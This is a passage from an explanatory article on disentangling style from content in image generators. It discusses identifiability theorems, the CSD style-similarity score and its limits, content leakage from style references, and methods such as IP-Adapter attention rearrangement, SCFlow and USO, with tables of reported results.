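| Painter B | 300 | 300 |

Painter A's style could consist of pastel colours and soft lines, with women just being the subject A chose, or women could be part of the style too. Both explanations fit all 1,000 pictures equally well. They differ only on whether a boat in the style of painter A would have a woman next to it, and that cell of the table is empty. Another 10,000 of painter A's pictures of women would not help decide between them.

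The problem is that some combinations of painter and subject never occur, not that painter and subject are related. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) assumes only that every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others, a weaker requirement than independence. If painter A had painted 399 women and one boat, painter and subject would still be strongly related, but the requirement would hold. The boat would also be evidence about the painter's style, although a single picture might have little influence on a model's training. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly requires every combination of style and content to be possible.

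Matching pairs from the filled cells can't replace the missing picture. If both painters portrayed the same woman, comparing the portraits would show how painter A handles colour and line. But the woman is in both portraits, so the comparison can't show whether A's style would add her to a picture of a boat. Perfect captions wouldn't help either. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) assumes captions from which every concept of interest can be recovered. Even with such captions, every caption that mentions A would also mention a woman, so the model would never be trained on A's style without one.

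When prompted for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, SDXL added a woman, as the second explanation predicts. This is an illustration rather than a test, because nobody has checked SDXL's training data, which may include some Kirchner pictures without women. But adding the woman may be a reasonable inference from the data. A person who knew nothing about painters and had seen only Kirchner's pictures of women might also conclude that a Kirchner has a woman in it.

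People avoid this mistake because they have seen how other painters work. If a thousand painters each painted women and boats, and hardly any added women to their paintings of boats, we can reasonably assume that painter A wouldn't either. The bilinear model of Tenenbaum and Freeman makes this kind of assumption explicit and uses it to fill in missing cells. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, because some artists put the same figure into everything.

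Experiments on whether CLIP, a large network, makes this inference have had mixed results. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP handled unseen combinations of objects as well as familiar ones, provided that each object was common enough in the training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested combinations of an object and a kind of picture, such as a sketch, which is closer to the problem of painter and subject. It found that CLIP had only a weak ability to handle unseen combinations and still did worse than models that had seen the objects in that kind of picture. Neither study involved generating pictures, but they suggest that unseen combinations of an object and a style may be harder than unseen combinations of objects.

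A similar experiment with an image generator would be fairly simple. One could train small models on the table above with 0, 1, 10 or 100 boats by painter A, vary the number of other painters, and count how often a woman appears when the prompt asks for A's boats. If adding painters helps the model separate style from content, women should appear less often even when the training data has no boats by A.

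### Do the theorems apply to large diffusion models?

The impossibility result applies to learning without captions, so a text-to-image model may still separate style from content. Captions supply a lot of the missing information. The web contains captioned pictures of red cars, blue cars, red dresses and blue dresses, and few combinations of colour and object are missing. This may be one reason Yang and colleagues could change an object's colour in FLUX without changing the object. Many more combinations of painter and subject are missing. If a painter's name appears with only a few subjects, the captions leave much the same ambiguity as unlabelled pictures would.

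The positive results don't transfer directly either. Those of Daunhawer and of Cai come closest to describing CLIP, but several of their assumptions fail there. The theorems assume unlimited data, perfect training, and factors that all vary continuously, whereas "pelican" and "teapot" are categories. In an experiment by Daunhawer and colleagues, the encoder should have discarded the captions' phrasing, but it kept enough information to predict it with 48–80% accuracy. They attribute this to phrasing being categorical.

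Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem also requires the encoder to have as many outputs as there are content factors, and nobody knows that number for web images. They found that an encoder with too many outputs used the extra ones for style, and that one with too few mixed up part of the content.

The image generator is even further from the theory, because it learns to remove noise, not to match pairs. The language models that have replaced CLIP in many newer systems don't learn by matching pictures with captions either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) does offer a theorem for text-to-image diffusion models, in which captions help to identify the individual visual concepts in a picture. The theorem depends on a sparsity condition (roughly, that each concept has direct links to only a few others), which the paper's practical method only approximates. A Cubist style seems unlikely to meet the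 condition, because it affects every shape in the picture.

Two 2026 papers take more modest approaches. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* calls perfect identifiability generally unrealistic for modern models and proves approximate versions instead. Different training runs may then produce similar representations, but showing that these match the true factors still requires assumptions about how the data arose. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* leaves a finished diffusion model unchanged and trains an additional encoder on its internal representations, using the order of events in time or other extra information. It studies changing scenes rather than artistic style, and its proof assumes that the diffusion model has kept all the relevant information. A similar approach could use pairs of pictures to look for style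 in an existing generator, but the person choosing the pairs would again decide what counts as style.

The quality of a model's pictures is no evidence that it has separated style from content. The program that draws pelicans from u and v makes exactly the same pictures as the one that uses s and c. The difference appears only when someone tries to change the colours without changing the bird.

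## How well do current methods keep style and content apart?

Users often give a model a reference picture for the style and a prompt for the content, hoping it will copy only the style, such as the colours in a picture of a bird but not the bird. Many methods attempt this, and their pictures often look convincing. It is harder to tell how well they separate style from content, because style is usually measured with a neural network that was itself trained on style labels.

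### How the CSD score works

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, introduced the contrastive style descriptor (CSD). They defined style as the global characteristics of a picture that people identify with an artist or a movement. For training data, they searched the captions of 12 million web pictures for the names of artists, media and movements. After they removed duplicates and very common tags, 511,921 pictures and 3,840 tags remained.

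They started from CLIP's image encoder and trained it to give similar vectors to pictures that share a tag. If pictures i and j share one, and s_ij is the cosine similarity of their vectors, the loss for the pair is

loss = −log [exp(s_ij / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / 0.1)]

where k runs over the other pictures in the batch. Suppose picture i has a similarity of 0.6 to its partner and 0.4 and 0.1 to two pictures with other tags. The loss is 0.13. If the similarity to the first of those two rises to 0.6 as well, the loss rises to 0.70, so training pushes that picture away. A smaller part of the training compares two versions of the same picture, which the program may flip, rotate or resize but never recolours or blurs. The encoder therefore learns to ignore some changes in layout while staying sensitive to colour.

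The CSD score of two pictures is the cosine similarity of their vectors. To test it, the team took paintings by 1,119 artists from WikiArt and found each painting's nearest neighbour. The neighbour was by the same artist 64.6% of the time with CSD, 59.4% with ordinary CLIP and 0.09% with a random pick. Most of the ability was therefore already in CLIP, and CSD added 5.2 percentage points.

The labels also limit what the score measures, because two pictures that share only a medium count as having the same style, however different they look. *MegaStyle* (2026) argues that such coarse labels make the scores unreliable, and offers its own encoder as a replacement. The loss also doesn't stop the encoder from identifying a style by a recurring subject, such as the guitars in Cubist pictures.

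### Does the score respond to content?

Somepalli's team generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from prompts that named an artist, then found each picture's nearest neighbour in the tagged collection. Some prompts also specified a subject. The table gives the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour was tagged with the artist named in the prompt.

| Subject in the prompt | CSD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
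| None | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Woman | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| House | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Dog | 4.9% | 2.3% |

When the prompt doesn't specify a subject, the generator can produce one that the artist often painted, which would help an encoder that recognises artists partly by their subjects. Asking for a dog removes that help. Somepalli and colleagues prefer the explanation that Stable Diffusion imitates an artist less well on subjects the artist rarely painted. Both explanations are probably true, and the experiment can't separate them. With dogs, CSD kept a fifth of its success rate and CLIP only a tenth, so CSD seems to depend less on the subject.

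The scores are also hard to compare between artists. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, collected 1,799 works by 91 artists and calculated, for each artist,

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − median similarity to the closest other artist

For Delacroix this gap is 0.372 − 0.455 = −0.083, so two of his paintings are typically less alike, according to CSD, than a Delacroix and a Goya. The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists, but it stayed clearly negative for only two of them, Delacroix and Kyōsai, when Frochte resampled the works. Two works by Goya have a median similarity of 0.780. A score of 0.55 would therefore be high for an imitation of Delacroix but low for an imitation of Goya. Most papers report averages that combine such cases.

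Frochte trained a LoRA for FLUX on works by Kyōsai, and 53 of the 60 pictures it generated scored closer to another Japanese artist, Sharaku, than to Kyōsai. After a correction for crowded regions of the embedding, 47 of the 60 were closer to Kyōsai, so the first result was largely due to the scoring method. The correction didn't help for Levitan, whose imitations mostly stayed closer to Shishkin than to Levitan. Both men painted Russian landscapes, so a high similarity between them could come from their style or their subject matter.

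Human ratings avoid some of these problems but have their own. When Somepalli's team asked 30 people to pick the work by the same artist from four options, they did worse than most of the networks. But attributing paintings is a specialised skill that a user who wants a matching look doesn't need. The test in *World Editing* (2026) is closer to that user's situation. Nine people with gaming experience judged whether 40 generated textures matched a game's art style. When an accepted texture was paired with a rejected one, CSD scored the accepted one higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 66% for a competing measure. The sample is small and the textures are unlike the paintings CSD learned from, but the result is a reason not to use the score for everything that people call style.

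### The girl with the unwanted hat

*Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (Dong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of content leakage. When the style reference contains a hat and the prompt is "a girl", the generated image shows a girl with a hat.

They trace the problem to the way systems feed a reference picture to the generator, and IP-Adapter, a common add-on for Stable Diffusion, is their main case. It passes the reference through CLIP's image encoder, and a small network turns the result into four extra tokens. The cross-attention layers then compute

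output = attention to the text tokens + λ × attention to the image tokens

where λ sets the strength of the reference. As with words, the weights over the image tokens add up to one. Every region of the new picture therefore takes in something from the reference, even where nothing in it matches. The four tokens have no separate roles either, so the user can't remove one that stands for the hat and keep one that stands for the brushwork.

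The tokens include the hat because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and captions are more likely to mention a hat than a brushstroke. IP-Adapter then learned from 10 million pictures to reconstruct each picture from its own embedding. Reproducing the hat lowers the training error, and nothing in the training rewards leaving it out. Dong and colleagues think the model also tends to follow the picture and neglect the prompt because a picture contains much more information than a short prompt.

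The standard scores can easily miss content that leaks from the reference image. Researchers usually check content by calculating the CLIP similarity between the output and the prompt, but a girl in a hat is still a good match for "a girl", even if the hat came from the reference. Leaked content may even raise the style score. *CleanStyle* (2026) measured style with CLIP and with DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, and found that outputs could score highly when they contained wheat fields or puppets from the reference.

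Several recent papers therefore measure leakage separately. *Only-Style* (2025) calculates the CLIP similarity between the output and a description of the reference's subject. *SafeStyle* (2026) counts an output as leaked if it is closer to the reference's subject than to the prompt's. It pairs 24 references with ten prompts about unrelated subjects, because leakage is hard to see when the subjects are alike. For example, if the reference is a portrait of a woman and the prompt asks for a woman, a system that copies the sitter will seem to have followed the prompt.

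A hat may be too small to affect either measure. *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) instead has a vision-language model list the objects in both pictures, then calculates what share of the reference's other objects appear in the output. If the reference contains a hat, a chair and a vase, and only the hat appears in the output, the score is one third. But the lists leave out broad regions such as sky, water and fields, so the wheat fields in *CleanStyle* wouldn't count. The same paper calculates CSD against other pictures in the reference's style category that don't show its subject, so copying the reference's objects raises CSD less.

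All these measures require someone to decide what counts as content. The circle in CoTyle's red paper-cut isn't an object, so a list of objects would probably leave it out. A system could then copy the circle every time without any recorded leakage.

### Weakening the reference where it carries content

Dong's team reduces leakage without training a new model. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the image prompt switched on for only some steps or layers. Early steps and deep layers mainly transferred the reference's layout and subject, intermediate steps transferred more of the style, and the outer layers transferred texture and fine detail. These results roughly match those of the prompt swaps behind B-LoRA and SplitFlux.

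So they replaced the single strength λ with a separate strength for each combination of step and layer. They calculated each one by multiplying a factor for the step (0.9, 2.0 or 5.0) by a factor for the layer's depth (0.1, 0.4 or 0.7).

| Layers | Steps 1–15 | Steps 16–25 | Steps 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Intermediate | 0.36 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Outer | 0.63 | 1.40 | 3.50 |

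(The table counts steps from the start of generation, as the paper's explanation does. The paper's pseudocode counts them from the end, which would give the early steps the most weight, the opposite of what the method intends.) While the layout is forming, the deep layers receive almost none of the reference. By the time the strengths become large, the girl's outline should be mostly fixed, so a hat is less likely to appear.

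The other half of the method is negative content guidance. The user describes the unwanted content in words, such as "a hat", and CLIP's text encoder turns the description into a vector that takes the place of the image prompt. Ordinary guidance starts from the prediction without a prompt. Here it starts from a mixture:

e(start) = 0.7 e(no prompt) + 0.3 e(hat)

e = e(start) + w[e(prompt and reference) − e(start)]

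Suppose that, for one entry of the latent, the network predicts 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 for the hat and 0.28 for the prompt with the reference. With w = 7, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7 × 0.08 = 0.76. The mixture is 0.23, and the new result is 0.23 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.58. The prediction moves less far in the direction that the hat shares with the reference. (The predictions are invented.)

This works because, as the team points out, content is easier to put into words than style. The method also lets the user decide what counts as style. A user can write "a circle" in the description if they think the circle belongs to the paper-cut's subject, or leave it out if they think it belongs to the style.

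The published pictures show less leakage than those of five other methods, and each part of the method helps on its own. The numerical evidence is thin because the team found no suitable metric for the separation and instead ran a user study in which people chose the best three of six pictures.

| Method | Share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Rearranged attention with negative guidance | 29.2% |
| Swapping self-attention | 21.2% |
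| B-LoRA | 16.9% |
| StyleAligned | 13.6% |
| InstantStyle | 10.7% |
| IP-Adapter | 8.4% |

If the three choices counted equally, no method could get more than 33.3%, which would mean people chose the new method in about 88% of comparisons and plain IP-Adapter in about 25%. But Dong's team doesn't give the number of participants or comparisons. It also asked people to judge separation, style and match with the prompt together, so the votes don't show how often a hat still appears.

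The study also didn't test combinations of subject and style that were absent from the model's training images. The method uses Stable Diffusion and IP-Adapter unchanged, so finding such a combination would require searching the images they were trained on.

### Learning to merge, then running it backwards

Ma, Gui and colleagues (2025) had much better control over the training data for *SCFlow* because they made it themselves. They took 10,000 photographs from a stock site and used an image generator to redraw each one in 51 styles, working from a rough scribble of the original. The resulting 510,000 pictures cover every combination of photograph and style.

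SCFlow never has to be told what pure style or pure content looks like. It only learns to merge. Each training example has a content reference, such as a pelican in any style, a style reference, such as anything at all in paper-cut style, and a target, the paper-cut pelican. A program turns all three into CLIP image vectors and arranges them as

x_0 = [content reference, style reference]

x_1 = [target, target]

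x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1

The network learns to predict the direction x_1 − x_0 from x_t. This is flow matching, as in newer image generators, but with real data at both ends instead of noise at one. To merge two pictures, the program starts from x_0, follows the predicted direction and averages the two halves of the result. To separate a picture, it starts from two copies of that picture's vector and follows the direction in reverse. One half of the result should contain the content and the other half the style. Another generator can turn the vectors back into pictures.

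The backward run can't recover the original references, because many different pairs of references lead to the same target. Training minimises squared error, so the network does best by predicting the average of those pairs. The earlier table of darkness values, with 4 filled in for the comic kitchen, is a small example.

| | Pelican | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-cut | 6 | 8 |
| Comic | 3 | 4 |

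For the paper-cut pelican, the content half is the average pelican, (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5, and the style half is the average paper-cut, (6 + 8) / 2 = 7. SCFlow takes a single step by default, so a perfectly trained network would return exactly these averages. Ma and colleagues say style and content separate because a flow can run in both directions. The complete table seems at least as important, and a network trained to predict the two averages directly might do about as well. The table's importance also fits the impossibility result, because the table supplies information that pictures alone don't.

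The team trained on 70% of the photographs and tested on the rest. In one test, they grouped the vectors automatically and scored how well the groups matched the true labels, with 1 being a perfect match. In others, they checked whether a real picture's nearest neighbour showed the same kind of object or came from the same artist.

| Test | SCFlow | CLIP | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups match 51 styles | 0.870 | 0.402 | 0.724 |
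| Groups match 200 contents | 0.836 | 0.537 | 0.335 |
| Same object, ImageNet photographs | 66.3% | 67.1% | 56.5% |
| Same artist, WikiArt | 65.3% | 59.4% | 64.6% |

The two content tests used CSD's second output, which is for content. SCFlow separates style from content very well in pictures like those it was trained on. On real art and photographs, it does about as well as the better of the other two models, which is still notable for a single model that handles both style and content.

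### Where SCFlow leaks

Some of the same researchers later found that SCFlow separates style from content less cleanly than this suggests. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCFlow's style vectors retain objects from the original picture, for instance with ink painting. SCFlow's content vectors tend to keep the main object and lose the rest of the scene. With real paintings, the style output for Cubism was only weakly Cubist.

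They added a contrastive loss, which pulls together vectors with the same label, and compared the versions with and without it on 14 styles that neither had seen in training. In the first three rows below, the program had to match a vector with the right text description. In the last row, it looked for the vector's nearest neighbour among pictures in both new and familiar styles.

| Test | SCFlow | CLIP | With contrastive loss |
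|---|---|---|---|
| Content, by description | 48.9% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| Familiar styles, by description | 60.2% | 68.4% | 89.1% |
| New styles, by description | 38.6% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| New styles, by nearest neighbour | 55.9% | 38.3% | 65.0% |

For new styles, SCFlow is far worse than CLIP by one measure and far better by the other, probably because its vectors for pictures in the same style lie close together but have drifted away from the words for that style. This drift wouldn't affect a system that only compares pictures with each other, but it might affect one that combines the vectors with text.

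Good results on the artificial table also predicted little about performance on real art. A purely contrastive network trained on the same pictures grouped them better than SCFlow did, by both style and content. But on WikiArt, the nearest neighbour it found had the right label in only 41.8% of cases, compared with 67.0% for SCFlow.

Of the approaches here, only SCFlow has a clear test on unseen material. Every test photograph was new, but the network was trained on each of the 51 styles applied to about 7,000 other photographs. For styles and contents that were both new, the original paper shows pictures but gives no scores. Nobody left a single combination of style and content out of training, such as all boats in one style, so the case of the painter who only painted women remains untested.

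### Triplets and a reward for style

In *USO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX to take a subject from one picture and a style from another. They had no complete table of subjects and styles, so they started with stylised pictures. For each one, a specialised model generated a different subject in the same style, and another model turned the picture into something like a photograph of the same subject. A vision-language model then filtered out poor matches. FLUX was trained to reproduce the original stylised picture, using the first generated picture as the style reference and the second as the content reference.

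The model that makes the photographs therefore affects what USO learns to count as style. If it turns a comic character with an enormous nose into a man with an ordinary one, USO learns that the enormous nose comes from the style. In some triplets the subject also changes pose or position, so that USO can't just copy the outlines of the content reference.

USO encodes the style reference with SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, and the content reference with FLUX's own autoencoder. When the team used the autoencoder for both, the CSD score for combining a given subject with a given style fell from 0.495 to 0.382, and the output resembled the subject less. This is good evidence that using separate encoders helps.

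USO's last component is a reward, added late in training as a loss term that falls as the output's style gets closer to the reference's, as measured by either a vision-language model or CSD. The team also used CSD to evaluate USO.

| Method | CSD score | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| USO | 0.495 | 0.283 |
| USO without the reward | 0.413 | 0.280 |
| StyleID | 0.407 | 0.230 |
| OmniStyle | 0.365 | 0.229 |

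Without the reward, USO's lead over StyleID shrinks from 0.088 to 0.006. Nearly all of its advantage in style therefore comes from training on a style score, quite possibly the same one used to evaluate it. If wheat fields raise an image's CSD score, training a generator to increase that score could teach it to paint them. CoTyle has a milder version of this problem, and *CLeaR* (2026) uses CSD both in its method and to evaluate the results.

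The gain may still be real. In a survey, experts and laypeople also rated USO highest for style similarity, though Wu and colleagues publish the ratings only as a chart. The reward also slightly improved the match with the prompt and, in a separate test, the resemblance to the subject, so style doesn't seem to have improved at the expense of content. But none of their scores counts objects copied from the style reference, so leakage could have increased unnoticed.

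USO's benchmark pairs 50 content pictures with 50 style references. The paper describes no check that these styles, or their combinations with the subjects, were absent from training. FLUX had already been trained on a very large collection of its own, which may have included them. High scores show that USO can combine many subjects with many styles, but they are weak evidence of how well it handles new combinations.

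### Does a stronger style cost fidelity to the prompt?

When Dong's team raised the strength of plain IP-Adapter from 0.2 to 0.4, more content from the reference image leaked into the pictures, while at lower strengths some pictures barely took on the style. The strength is a single number, λ, that multiplies everything taken from the reference, including both objects, such as a hat, and brushwork, so no setting can favour style over content. The team illustrates this with pictures and gives no scores for the different strengths.

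USO provides the closest figures. It compares five designs for the small network that passes style from SigLIP to the generator. The designs let through very different amounts of style, though they differ in more than the value of a single setting.

| Design | CSD score | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Resampler, SigLIP also retrained | 0.155 | 0.288 |
| Simple network, SigLIP also retrained | 0.179 | 0.288 |
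| Simple network | 0.277 | 0.284 |
| Resampler | 0.336 | 0.279 |
| Hierarchical, as in USO | 0.402 | 0.284 |

From the first row to the fourth, the style gets stronger and the match with the prompt gets slightly worse. The hierarchical design, which combines features from several layers of SigLIP, has the strongest style but not the worst match. CoTyle's two routes for style showed a similarly small drop in prompt match. So a better design can reduce the trade-off between style and prompt match.

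These numbers may understate how much content leaks from the reference. The prompt-match score varies by only 0.009 across the whole table, and it barely changes when a girl appears in an unwanted hat. A fairer test would raise the style strength in small steps, using the same seeds. At each step, it would count leaked objects and measure style against pictures that don't share the reference's subject.
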